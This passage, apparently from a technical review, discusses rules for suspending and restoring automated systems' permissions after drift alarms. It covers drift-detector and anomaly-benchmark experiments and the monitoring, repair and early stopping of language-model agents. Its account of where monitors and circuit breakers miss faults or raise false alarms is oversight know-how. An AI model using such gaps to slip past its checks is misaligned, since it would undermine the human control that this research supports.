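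- A combined risk score triggers milder steps, such as closer monitoring or additional human oversight.

An automated system can lose permission to act without having to stop immediately. A robot that stops while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair could cause the injury the rule was meant to prevent. Eide and Holt therefore have it slow down, complete the movement to a safe position and hand over to a qualified person. The restart program should similarly finish a restart it has already begun, unless finishing is more dangerous than stopping.

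Their treatment of gradual environmental change is less convincing. They would respond with a new certification or a revised description of permitted conditions, instead of narrowing the robot's permission. But drift in the inputs alone can triple the harm rate, as in the restart example. If recertification takes a month, the company needs a rule for that month, and the cautious rule is to narrow the robot's permission.

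### Cooldowns and restoration

A cleared alarm is not a sufficient reason to restore permission, because the suspension itself can clear the alarm. For example, if the metric counts harmful restarts, suspending restarts brings the count to zero.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* systems, which keep the backup in control until a stated release condition is met, from *unlatched* ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe again. An unlatched system can work for an aircraft because its position and speed can still be observed while the backup flies it. The restart program needs a latched system because its harm rate can't be observed while the program is stopped.

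A *cooldown* is a minimum time between suspension and restoration. It prevents rapid switching and gives engineers time to find the cause. It should last at least as long as outcome labels take to arrive. Otherwise, the company would decide whether to restore permission before learning how the last restarts went.

Restoration also needs a stricter standard than suspension. The company could suspend restarts when the lower bound rises above 5% and restore them only when a new upper bound, taken from a trial of supervised restarts, falls below 5%. Under each plan in the table, a program with a harm rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the trial.

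| Supervised restarts | Harmful restarts allowed | Chance of passing at 2% | Chance of passing at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 9% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 15% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% | 21% |

The shortest trial would reject most programs that are as safe as this one originally was. The longest would take about 34 hours at ten restarts an hour, but engineers can stop it early at the eleventh harmful restart. If 6% of restarts were harmful, that would happen after about 180 restarts. Repeating a failed trial until it succeeds defeats its purpose, because a program with a 5% harm rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten trials.

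Eide and Holt likewise let confirmed deviations reduce a robot's authority automatically, but allow only a designated oversight body to expand it. They argue that an unnecessary restriction is easier to correct than harm from excessive authority. They also warn against making restoration practically impossible, because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection. The person who restores permission should preferably not have targets that depend on keeping the program running.

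### When suspension ends the supply of outcome labels

In *shadow operation*, the program continues to record what it would do while people handle the cases. This costs little, does no direct harm, and can make up for some of the outcome labels that a company loses during a suspension.

Engineers who repair the servers discover which fault each one had, so the company can reweight the trial results by fault instead of by symptom. This reweighting correctly predicts a 6% harm rate after drift in the relation between symptoms and faults as well as in the inputs. The company still can't detect a change in the effect of a restart, because nobody sees what a restart now does to a failing disk.

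Only real restarts can show whether their effect has changed, so the company needs the supervised trial described above. It should choose the servers at random from those covered by the permission it wants to restore. If engineers pick the ones that look easy, the measured harm rate will be too low. If they veto a restart as too dangerous, the company can count it as harmful or exclude that kind of server from the restored permission.

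Eide and Holt propose four steps to recovery. In the first, the program acts only after a person confirms each consequential output. They call this shadow mode, although the program does produce actions. The second step is a supervised trial, and the third is an audit of the cause and the repair. Finally, a robot whose authorization was revoked must pass the full certification again. They don't specify how many cases each step requires, so a company would need a calculation like the one in the table.

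The company could also allow one randomly chosen restart an hour during a suspension, which would give it 336 outcomes in two weeks. At a 6% harm rate, about 20 of those restarts would be harmful. That may be acceptable for web servers, but not for servers that hold the only copy of a customer's data.

### When the action moves the metric

Restarts can also change the metric that the company uses to judge them. Suppose it watches the number of unresponsive servers. If faults double while restarts work well, that number hardly rises. If the company then suspends restarts for another reason, the number jumps, and conditions appear to have suddenly worsened.

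A *held-out comparison group* separates the two influences. It continues the randomized comparison from the first section by leaving a random share of faulty servers to engineers. With a tenth held out, distinguishing a 6% rate from a 2% rate requires about 103 held-out cases by that section's formula, which would take ten hours to collect. An even split needs more held-out cases, 185, but they would take less than four hours to collect.

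If the action is beneficial, held-out cases lose that benefit. A hospital might have to withhold follow-up appointments from patients whom a model rates as high risk. The comparison also fails if acting on one group affects cases in the other. Rerouting traffic away from one server increases the load on others, so a company would have to assign whole data centres to each group.

Wu and colleagues plan a *stepped-wedge* trial for ClinGuard, in which hospital units start with usual care and switch to the system at random times. Units that have not yet switched provide the comparison. Every unit eventually gets the system, but the comparison group disappears once they have all switched. To detect drift after that, the hospital would need to keep some cases or units under usual care.

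### When the fallback is worse than the action

Suppose 100 servers develop a fault every hour and engineers can repair 60. If the company suspends all restarts, the queue grows by 40 servers an hour and reaches 400 after ten hours. If 8% of waiting servers lose data, suspension does more harm than a restart program with a 6% harm rate.

A harm rate above a set limit is not enough to justify suspending the action. The company also has to know what the fallback would do under the same conditions, which it can estimate from a held-out group. It should update that estimate as the workload changes, because a fallback that is safe for 10 servers an hour may fail at 100.

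Narrowing the program's scope can sometimes avoid the problem. If slow-writing servers have risen to half of all cases, engineers can handle those 50 an hour while the program restarts the rest. But if the relation has drifted, narrowing the scope doesn't help enough, as the first section showed. The company must then either choose the less harmful of two bad options or add engineers before it suspends the program.

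### Four recent proposals

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine these elements in different ways:

| Proposal | What triggers a change | What happens to permission | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assured Autonomy*, by Dai and colleagues | Crossed thresholds and persistent breaches | Fewer allowed actions, then a conservative policy, then human authorization | None |
| *ARC-2*, by Eide and Holt | Four levels of deviation from certified behaviour | Narrower scope, suspension, revocation | None |
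| *ClinGuard*, by Wu and colleagues | Missed deadlines, near misses, drift | A lower level of autonomy | Bench tests |
| *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, by Fernandez | A precondition that is false or unknown | Refusal or a halt before the action | None |

Dai and colleagues organize their scheme as a loop from signal to trigger to action. Their signals include detection statistics, near misses and signs of an unstable queue, so the loop could react to an overloaded fallback as well as to a harmful action. They also require a named owner for each escalation and a record of the state, trigger, action and reason. Eide and Holt provide more detail on stopping and recovery but no numerical thresholds, because they have no operating data. They call the lack of empirical validation their framework's most important gap.

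ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy. At level 0 the system drafts actions without carrying them out, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 the system may carry out defined low-risk administrative tasks. An automatic *circuit breaker* lowers the level when monitoring signals deteriorate. A CUSUM chart compares current behaviour with a baseline from shadow operation. Signals from a single transaction can stop an action in progress, whereas drift across many transactions can only lower the level for later transactions.

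Wu and colleagues tested the software on deliberately inserted faults, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient information. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient records and 87.4% of 500 in records derived from real patients. The checks took less than 1% of the processing time, and one version of the circuit breaker acted in about half a millisecond.

These results show that the checks work on the faults they were built to catch. The researchers derived those faults from the system's own rules and acknowledge that an independent set is still needed. No transaction in the tests was approved, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests provide little evidence about safe actions that the system would allow. The researchers also didn't test whether drift lowers the autonomy level in time, or whether a lower level reduces harm to patients. The planned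 trial would be the first test in live care.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) replaces lasting permission with a fresh check before every action. The software looks up the conditions its authority depends on, then executes the action if they are met, denies it if they are not, and halts if it can't determine whether they are met. For a bank transfer, the conditions might be an active account, an amount within the limit and a risk rating that is certain enough. Earlier approval doesn't count, because the recipient's account may have been flagged since. After a halt, a recovery loop gathers the missing information and tries again.

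Fernandez claims that drift shows up as a failure of these checks, so safety requires no separate drift detector. A detector would only help the system avoid unnecessary halts. However, his enforcement procedure calls a drift detector immediately before each action. The claim also depends on defining safety narrowly to mean that no action proceeds unless the stated conditions hold. He acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee those conditions are complete or correct.

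Rechecking an action's preconditions works well for changes that appear in those preconditions, but it can miss a change in the action's effect. The restart program might require that the server is slow, that a recent backup exists and that no other repair is under way. If a restart now worsens 51% of failing disks instead of 11%, all three conditions can still hold, and the program will continue restarting servers.

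The company could close this gap by adding a current safety certificate to the preconditions. The program would then halt if the upper bound on harm rose above 5%, or if outcome labels stopped arriving and the certificate expired. But calculating that bound requires the statistical monitoring that the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

Fernandez also says that in safety-critical systems, halting is always preferable to acting without established authority. Eide and Holt's example of the robot lifting a patient is a clear exception. Fernandez does acknowledge that the method could halt a system indefinitely, and lists rapid switching and the work of specifying every precondition as other limitations. He leaves evaluation in real deployments to future work.

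Research on whether evidence of safety stays valid over time is scarce. Mirto and colleagues surveyed 262 papers and classified 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about validity over time. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the counts don't measure the papers' quality. Some experiments do test a link between drift and permission, such as Drift2Act, which is covered in the section on experiments in which an alarm changes what the system may do.

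## Experiments on how well drift detectors work

A rule that suspends an action after an alarm works only if the alarm is reliable. Researchers test an alarm's reliability by changing the data themselves or by using records of a change whose date they know.

### Changes made to images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested drift detectors on two public image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They added noise to images; rotated, moved and enlarged them; removed images of one class; and made adversarial changes, which are small changes calculated to mislead a classifier. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned. The detectors compared between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set with unaltered ones, at a significance level of 5%.

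Most of the detectors first summarize each image in a few numbers, because comparing raw pixels works less well. The most successful one records the probabilities that a trained image classifier assigns to the ten possible classes. For each class, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. Because there are ten tests, the detector reports a change only if at least one is significant at the 0.5% level, instead of the usual 5%. It doesn't need outcome labels for the new images. The table gives the share of trials in which this detector found the change.

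| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and enlargement | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, movement and enlargement | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Removal of images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| All simulated changes | 47% | 70% | 79% |

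The figure for each kind of change is rough because it comes from only 30 tests (two datasets, three fractions and five random splits). With 10,000 images, the detector found slight noise in 3 of the 30 tests, hardly more than expected by chance. Missing such faint noise may not matter. But the detector also missed the removal of a class in more than half of the tests, even with 1,000 cases, which the restart program takes ten hours to produce. This is more worrying because removing a class changes the mix of cases, and a change in the mix tripled the harm rate in the restart example.

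Testing raw pixels found 54% of all changes with 1,000 images, compared with 70% for the best detector. Another common method trains a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than guessing. This method found only 21% of changes with 100 images and 51% with 1,000.

The paper's main tables report detections but not false alarms. The paper does describe two correct alarms, but a company would have gained nothing by suspending an action on either. The first involved a dataset of 100 objects, each photographed from a full circle of angles. Rabanser and colleagues took the old images from one half of the circle and the new ones from the other half. The detectors found the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found drift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where they had expected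 none. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that most clearly belong to the new data and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The check can help a company decide whether an alarm deserves attention, but these images aren't a random sample, so their error rate isn't a reliable estimate of the current harm rate.

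### Drift in hospital records

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a naturally occurring change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. The disease brought an unusual pattern of lung damage, and fewer people came in with other diseases. The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 conditions.

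Kore and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the 14 conditions, hardly changed through the first wave. They measured it by the *AUROC*, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that compared the images and the classifier's outputs, without labels, did find drift at both the start and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

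Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. But a hospital deciding whether to keep using the classifier cares mainly about accuracy, and by that measure the alarm was needless. The detector also raised an alarm at the end of the wave. It compared images from two moving windows, 30 days apart, so it reacted to the return to normal as well as to the departure from it.

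However, the steady average does not prove that the model was safe. Kore and colleagues found that scores for individual conditions changed more with drift than the average did. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and drift could affect that software too. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women. If most patients are now women and the model makes more errors with women, the true error rate rises while the monthly check shows no change. A drift alarm would then be a good reason to choose a new sample for labelling, even if it isn't a reason to suspend the model.

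Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The detector detected the drift when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35, which raised that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which raised that group's share from 62% to about 73%. They could not explain the difference. Rarity alone doesn't account for it, because the detector was more sensitive to extra inpatients, who were the majority, than to extra outpatients. They warn that such a detector may protect some groups of patients better than others.

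Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector found an increase in male patients once 40% of the sample had been replaced with men, but with 500 images it never found the increase. The hospital system's records contain about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so even a large provider might need a month to notice this kind of change.

In other cases, drift and loss of accuracy have occurred together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers introduced images from another equipment manufacturer, age group or department, the drift test reacted and the model's accuracy fell.

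Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts every day whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Because they could check a prediction only later, they too chose a detector that needs no labels. The detector compares the distribution of the model's predictions between two sets of patients.

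| Change | Did the detector find it? |
|---|---|
| From community hospitals to academic hospitals | Yes |
| From academic hospitals to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer tests for markers of heart failure (BNP) or blood clots (D-dimer) at one hospital | Yes |
| A more sensitive test for heart damage (troponin) at two hospitals | No |
| The pandemic, with all its months taken together | No |
| The pandemic, in a moving window of 14 days | Yes, in April 2020 |

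The changes that the detector found somewhat worsened model performance. When Subasri and colleagues applied a model trained in community hospitals to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. The changes in blood testing lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. Doctors ordering fewer tests caused a detectable shift, but the more sensitive troponin test surprisingly did not. The pandemic result shows that the length of the window matters a lot, because a longer average can hide a month of unusual patients.

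Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic the retrained model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with the modest losses elsewhere in the study, and the figure needs independent confirmation.

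Neither study's main text gives a false-alarm rate. Kore and colleagues did not correct their significance levels for repeated testing, so some of their detections may be due to chance. Their evidence that detectors can pick up real changes is therefore better than their evidence about how often a hospital would have to investigate false alarms.

### The dispute over anomaly benchmarks

A larger number of experiments test detectors on *time series*, which are sequences of readings such as processor load or temperature. The task is usually to find *anomalies*, stretches of readings that someone has labelled as abnormal. Many anomalies are short, so a detector that finds them well isn't necessarily good at finding lasting drift. Companies often use the same software for both, however.

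Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that much of the apparent progress in this field was an illusion. Most papers tested their detectors on a few datasets from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and an academic group. Many of these series were trivial, by which Wu and Keogh meant that one line of basic code could solve them. Their line flags a reading when

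change since the last reading > recent mean change + c × recent standard deviation of changes + b

In some versions they dropped the recent mean or counted only rises. With suitable values of c, b and the length of the recent window, such lines solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%. This shows that a complicated model can succeed on these series without being able to do anything difficult. It doesn't show that the formula is a good detector, because they chose the values separately for each series and knew where the anomalies were.

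Wu and Keogh also found mistakes in the labels. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. The benchmark would have counted each of these as a false alarm if a detector had flagged it. One of the five official labels was also doubtful, because the anomaly attributed to the city's marathon came from a clock change on the same day.

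Other series contained far too many anomalies. In some NASA examples, more than half of the test readings belonged to a single anomaly. Many Yahoo anomalies came near the end of the record, perhaps because recording stopped when the system failed. A program that always flagged the last reading would therefore often be right.

Wu and Keogh called on researchers to abandon these datasets and published the UCR Anomaly Archive as a replacement. Each of its 250 series has exactly one anomaly, which the detector must locate. Wu and Keogh used evidence from outside the series to confirm subtle anomalies. For example, they used an electrocardiogram taken at the same time to locate the irregular beat in a record of a patient's pulse.

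### Scoring rules that flatter detectors

A detector can also look good because of how researchers count its successes. For years, they usually used *point adjustment*, which credits a detector with catching every reading in an anomaly if it flags any of them.

Take a record of 2,000 readings with one anomaly that lasts 100. A program flags 40 readings at random, of which about 2 fall within the anomaly and 38 outside. The usual score is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) and *recall* (the share of anomalous readings that are flagged):

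F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Without adjustment, precision is 5%, recall is 2% and F1 is 0.03. With adjustment, the program gets credit for all 100 anomalous readings, so precision rises to 100/138, or 72%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.84. The program has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of those readings.

In 2022, Kim and co-authors found that random scores beat the leading detectors on most real benchmark datasets under point adjustment but came last without it, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024).

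Point adjustment also gives no extra credit for early detection, a criticism reported in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023). An alarm in the last minute of a two-hour fault scores as well as one in the first, which is a problem when the alarm is supposed to stop an action. The same survey describes a stricter version that counts an anomaly as found only if the alarm comes within the anomaly's first k readings. This version suits automated actions much better because a company can set k from the delay it can tolerate.

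Researchers have since introduced several replacements. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them with detectors that had no skill, such as one that outputs random numbers. The table gives the share of the 250 UCR series on which a no-skill detector reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors.

| Scoring rule | One attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
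|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credit for flags near an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC (ranking of anomalous above normal readings) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR (precision at different levels of recall) | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All three rules work reasonably well if researchers report a single run. They differ when someone runs a program many times and publishes only the best result. VUS-PR remains reliable in that case because anomalies are rare. In a typical UCR series, 0.34% of readings are anomalous, so random flags have a precision of about 0.34%, and luck seldom raises it much. VUS-ROC is near 0.5 for random scores but varies widely, because a detector has only one chance to be right or wrong in a series with one anomaly.

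Lyu's work is a single-author preprint. Its six real detectors are fairly simple, so 90% of their best score is not always a high standard. Researchers should still follow its advice to report how many runs they made and to prefer scores based on precision.

### Corrected benchmarks and recent results

The 2024 benchmark TSB-AD applies many of these lessons. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), it contains 1,070 series from 40 collections and keeps the series used to tune a detector separate from those used in the final test. Its main score is VUS-PR.

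The TSB-AD benchmark departs from some of Wu and Keogh's advice. Its makers kept series from Yahoo and NASA after checking the labels, as the dataset list in *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) shows. Wu and Keogh also want exactly one anomaly per series, because this makes scoring simple. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a detector and tests it on TSB-AD, counts that restriction among the unrealistic assumptions that the new benchmark corrects. A detector used for monitoring must also cope with long periods that contain no anomaly, and a series with a guaranteed anomaly can't test that.

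The most recent results come from *LEAP* (2026), which compares its own detector with 23 others on 350 single-metric series. A perfect VUS-PR score is 1.

| Detector | Mean VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| LEAP | 0.62 |
| PaAno, with an added processing step | 0.58 |
| TSPulse | 0.54 |
| PaAno alone | 0.52 |
| MOMENT and TimesFM | 0.30 to 0.37 |

All of these are neural networks. In 2020, Wu and Keogh knew of no convincing evidence that deep learning did much better than simple methods, so the ranking is some evidence of progress since then. But LEAP's developers ran the comparison themselves, and LEAP led only narrowly, beating the improved PaAno on 202 of the 350 series and on five of nine scoring rules. MOMENT and TimesFM are large pretrained models, and their low scores suggest that broad training on time series doesn't by itself make a good anomaly detector.

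Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. The detector in *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), designed for monitoring power plants, scored about 0.38 on an older benchmark, TSB-UAD, and still outperformed the methods compared with it. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that surveys agree that no single detector is best for every kind of data. A company should therefore test several on its own past metrics.

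### From a good score to a useful alarm

Anomalies make up 4.5% of the readings in the single-metric part of TSB-AD, according to *PaAno+* (2026). They are usually much rarer in production, so a larger share of alarms is false (see the section on control charts). If a detector flags 80% of abnormal readings and 2% of normal ones, 65% of its flags on the benchmark are correct. If only 0.03% of readings are abnormal, like the share of hours with harmful drift in the restart example, 1% of its flags are correct.

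Many benchmark tests also give the detector information it wouldn't have in use. In *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), as in TSB-AD's standard procedure, the detector receives the complete series before it has to find anything, and the software scales the readings by the mean and spread of the whole series. The detector can then use later readings to recognize the start of a fault, which it couldn't do in live monitoring, so such a test provides little information about detection delay.

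The sample sizes in the image and hospital experiments don't measure detection delay either, because Rabanser and colleagues compared two separate batches, one from before the change and one from after it. In use, the first batch after a change would contain both old and new cases, and the detector would test repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues leave continuous data, where neighbouring readings resemble each other, for future work.

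If an experiment only counts detections, a detector that finds a change after 3 hours scores the same as one that finds it after 30. In the restart example, the slower detector would allow ten times as many extra harmful restarts.

Artificial changes can also be much cruder than real ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months of monitoring with 100 images a day, which is closer to real use than a single comparison. But its changes included switches from adults' chest X-rays to children's and from chest X-rays to other kinds of X-ray. A hospital is more likely to see a slow change in which patients it treats. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* explains that such shifts are particularly hard to detect, because hospitals often don't record the characteristics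 that define the affected group. Experimenters who create drift by sex or age can only use recorded characteristics.

Finally, almost none of these experiments examine what happens after an alarm. They may measure whether a model became less accurate, but not the harm from its actions or from suspending them. A few studies go further. For example, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a system exceeds its risk limit when monitoring controls what it may do.

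## Experiments in which an alarm changes what the system may do

Whether a timely alarm prevents harm depends on what the system does next. Four studies from 2026 tested monitoring together with a response. In one, an image classifier keeps working automatically only while its error rate, estimated from sampled outcomes, is low enough. In the other three, software controls whether a language model may continue a single run or send a single answer.

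### Seven responses to drift

Lamaakal and colleagues designed a controller called Drift2Act for a classifier that receives one case at each time step. The controller compares the latest 256 cases with 2,048 cases from the start of the deployment. Most of its signals need no outcome labels. These include how far the new images differ from the old ones, whether one subgroup has changed more than the rest, and how uncertain the classifier's predictions have become.

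The controller uses these signals to calculate the probabilities of four states: no drift, drift in the inputs, drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and drift in one subgroup. It updates them at every step by Bayes' rule, much as Shiryaev's method does. Lamaakal and colleagues trained this part on 200 artificial drift episodes per dataset, so it may not detect kinds of drift they didn't simulate.

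Which remedy works better depends on the kind of drift. In the artificial episodes where the inputs had drifted, adapting the classifier to recent unlabelled cases lowered its error rate by 7 percentage points within 150 steps, while requesting outcome labels lowered it by 2.5 points. Where the relation between inputs and outcomes had drifted, adapting the classifier lowered the error rate by 3 points and requesting labels lowered it by 7.5.

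Whether the classifier may keep working depends on a safety certificate. The controller draws n cases at random from a window of 1,024, obtains their labels after a delay of 50 steps, and calculates

upper bound = error rate in the sample + √[log(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n)]

Here δ is this step's share of a total error budget of 5%, which shrinks with each step. If the bound is at or below 20%, the controller picks the mild response with the largest expected net benefit. If the bound is above 20%, the controller immediately hands cases to people and schedules a stronger remedy.

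| Response | Cost in units | When the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 0 | Bound at or below 20% |
| Recalibrate the classifier's confidence | 0.2 | Bound at or below 20% |
| Adapt the classifier without labels | 1 | Bound at or below 20% |
| Request outcome labels | 0.05 per label | Bound at or below 20% (sampling for the certificate always continues) |
| Hand cases to people | 0.3 | Bound above 20% |
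| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 | Bound above 20%, at most once in 400 steps |
| Retrain | 12 | Bound above 20%, at most once in 800 steps |

This is a certificate rule, so the classifier can lose its permission just because there are too few labels. The controller saves labels by requesting only 8 per step in calm periods. It requests 32 when a signal is strong or the bound is within two points of the limit, and 64 when the bound is above the limit.

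### Equal detection speed, different outcomes

The main test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from hospitals that use different stains and scanners. The classifier must check the images for tumours. Lamaakal and colleagues gave it images from one hospital at a time, then returned to an earlier hospital. In the table, a false intervention is any response other than continuing unchanged when the error rate is within the limit.

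| Method | Violations of the limit | Detection delay (steps) | Recovery time (steps) | Cost | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 | 5% |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 35 | 96 | 41.5 | 21% |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 18 | 74 | 58.0 | 82% |
| Controller without certificate | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 | 16% |
| Controller with certificate | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 | 10% |

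Alarm-only monitoring detected drift almost as quickly as the full controller, so a faster alarm can't explain the difference in violations. Most of the improvement came from acting on the alarm, since the controller without a certificate reduced violations from 46 to 7. Adding the certificate eliminated the remaining 7 and cut recovery time by more than a third, but raised cost by about six units.

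The certificate also reduced false interventions, even though it made the rule stricter. Lamaakal and colleagues explain that a few labels could show that a noisy signal was harmless. The system needlessly took the most disruptive actions, retraining or returning to an earlier version, in only 1% of steps.

Results depended on how quickly labels arrived and how many were available. With a delay of 100 steps instead of 50, recovery took 78 steps and there was one violation. With a budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, recovery took 86 steps and there were two violations. On a stream of Amazon reviews in date order, the full controller had no violations, compared with 41 for alarm-only monitoring.

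### Problems with the published figures

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the results are inconsistent with the definitions. The appendix defines a violation as any step where the error rate exceeds 20%, and recovery time as the number of steps from the start of drift until the error rate is back at or below 20%. The full controller takes 62 steps to recover, so it should have about 62 violations, but it has none. Alarm-only monitoring should have at least 210 violations, but it has 46. The two measures might treat cases handed to people differently, which could explain the full controller's figures but not those of alarm-only monitoring, which never hands over a case.

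The costs are also inconsistent. Constant adaptation costs one unit per step, so a total of 58 implies a stream of 58 steps. Scheduled retraining costs 12 units every 1,200 steps, so a total of 41.5 implies a stream of about 4,000 steps. Alarm-only monitoring always leaves the system unchanged, so it should cost nothing.

The mathematical bound holds under adaptive sampling. The controller may use earlier results to decide how many labels to request, because the bound covers every sample size at once. But the controller must still choose the cases uniformly at random from the window.

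However, the bound is very loose. With 64 labels, the allowance for sampling error is 31 percentage points at the first step and 45 points at the thousandth, so even a sample with no errors could not certify a rate below 20%. Certifying a classifier whose true error rate is 10% would take about 880 labels at the first step and about 1,640 at the thousandth, and the window contains fewer than 1,640 cases. Yet the full controller left the classifier alone in 90% of the steps that were within the limit, so the experiments presumably combined labels from many steps or used a tighter bound than the published bound.

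The certificate also reacts slowly because it covers the average over the whole window. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, that average doesn't pass 20% until about 560 steps later, including the label delay. Until then the certificate can remain valid, and while it is valid the rule permits only the four mild responses. A shorter window would react sooner but would contain fewer cases to label.

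Finally, the penalty for handing cases to people is 0.3 units no matter how many cases are already waiting, and the result tables don't give the share of cases handed over. The controller may have avoided some violations by leaving the hard cases to staff. The comparison supports acting on alarms, but its figures aren't a reliable basis for estimating how much harm a company would prevent.

### Checking and repairing an agent's work

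A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose a series of steps, such as looking up prices with a tool and adding them up. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares two kinds of alarm for such agents. The first is a behavioural monitor, which learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, including its text, the tool it uses and the model's uncertainty. A CUSUM chart then adds up the differences between the predicted and actual steps. The second is a set of fixed checks, including one that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results and one that confirms the agent made every required tool call.

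At the level of randomness used in normal service, recalculating totals caught 60% of failed runs and the behavioural monitor caught 54%. The difference in false positives was larger, with the checks flagging none of the 63 correct runs and the monitor flagging 11 (17%). Adding the check for required calls raised the share of failures caught to 96%.

Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in these same runs, so he collected 120 new runs and applied the checks unchanged. Recalculating totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. Again, neither check flagged a correct run. The new set contained only 64 correct runs, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4.6%.

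The behavioural monitor also failed when the agent used a different language model. When trained on one model's runs, it flagged 75% of another model's healthy runs on the same kind of task and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. It worked much better after training on the second model's healthy runs. The checks caught all 110 of the second model's failures and flagged none of its 10 correct runs, without any such adjustment.

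Fixed checks work only where engineers know what a correct run must satisfy. They can verify a total, but many tasks have no comparable test. They also miss a wrong price if a tool returns it in the usual form, because the agent's total still agrees with the data it received.

Dubey's software also tried to repair the 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged. It returned each run to its last step of gathering facts and continued from there:

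| What the agent received before trying again | Share of failed runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a second attempt by chance) | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The detailed finding, often with the correct total | 36% |

Naming the failed check was the only method that remained significantly better than a second attempt after correction for the number of methods tested. It raised the share of correct runs from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. These totals appear to come from the runs Dubey used to develop the checks, so the repair result still needs to be tested on new runs.

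Repair worked less well when the tools were at fault. Retrying a broken tool produced the same result, so the software escalated the problem. In five tests with an agent stuck in a loop, the software ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30. Stopping early saves time and money but doesn't complete the task.

### Stopping coding agents early

An agent can work for hundreds of steps on a task it will never finish, which is expensive even if it does no other harm. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to stop such runs early. They ran a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults. Their software learned stopping rules from 180 runs, and they tested the rules on the other 120.

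The learning software searched combinations of 5,356 simple conditions, such as whether the agent had repeated a failed action, and produced seven rules. At each step, the monitor's formula multiplies an evidence score by 1.065 if any rule applies and by 0.77 if none does. The monitor stops the run when the score reaches 100.

An agent can therefore have several bad steps and still have a chance to finish. Even if a rule applied at every step, the evidence would not reach 100 until step 73. To stop a run at step 100, a rule must have applied in at least 95 steps, and to stop it at step 500, in at least 418.

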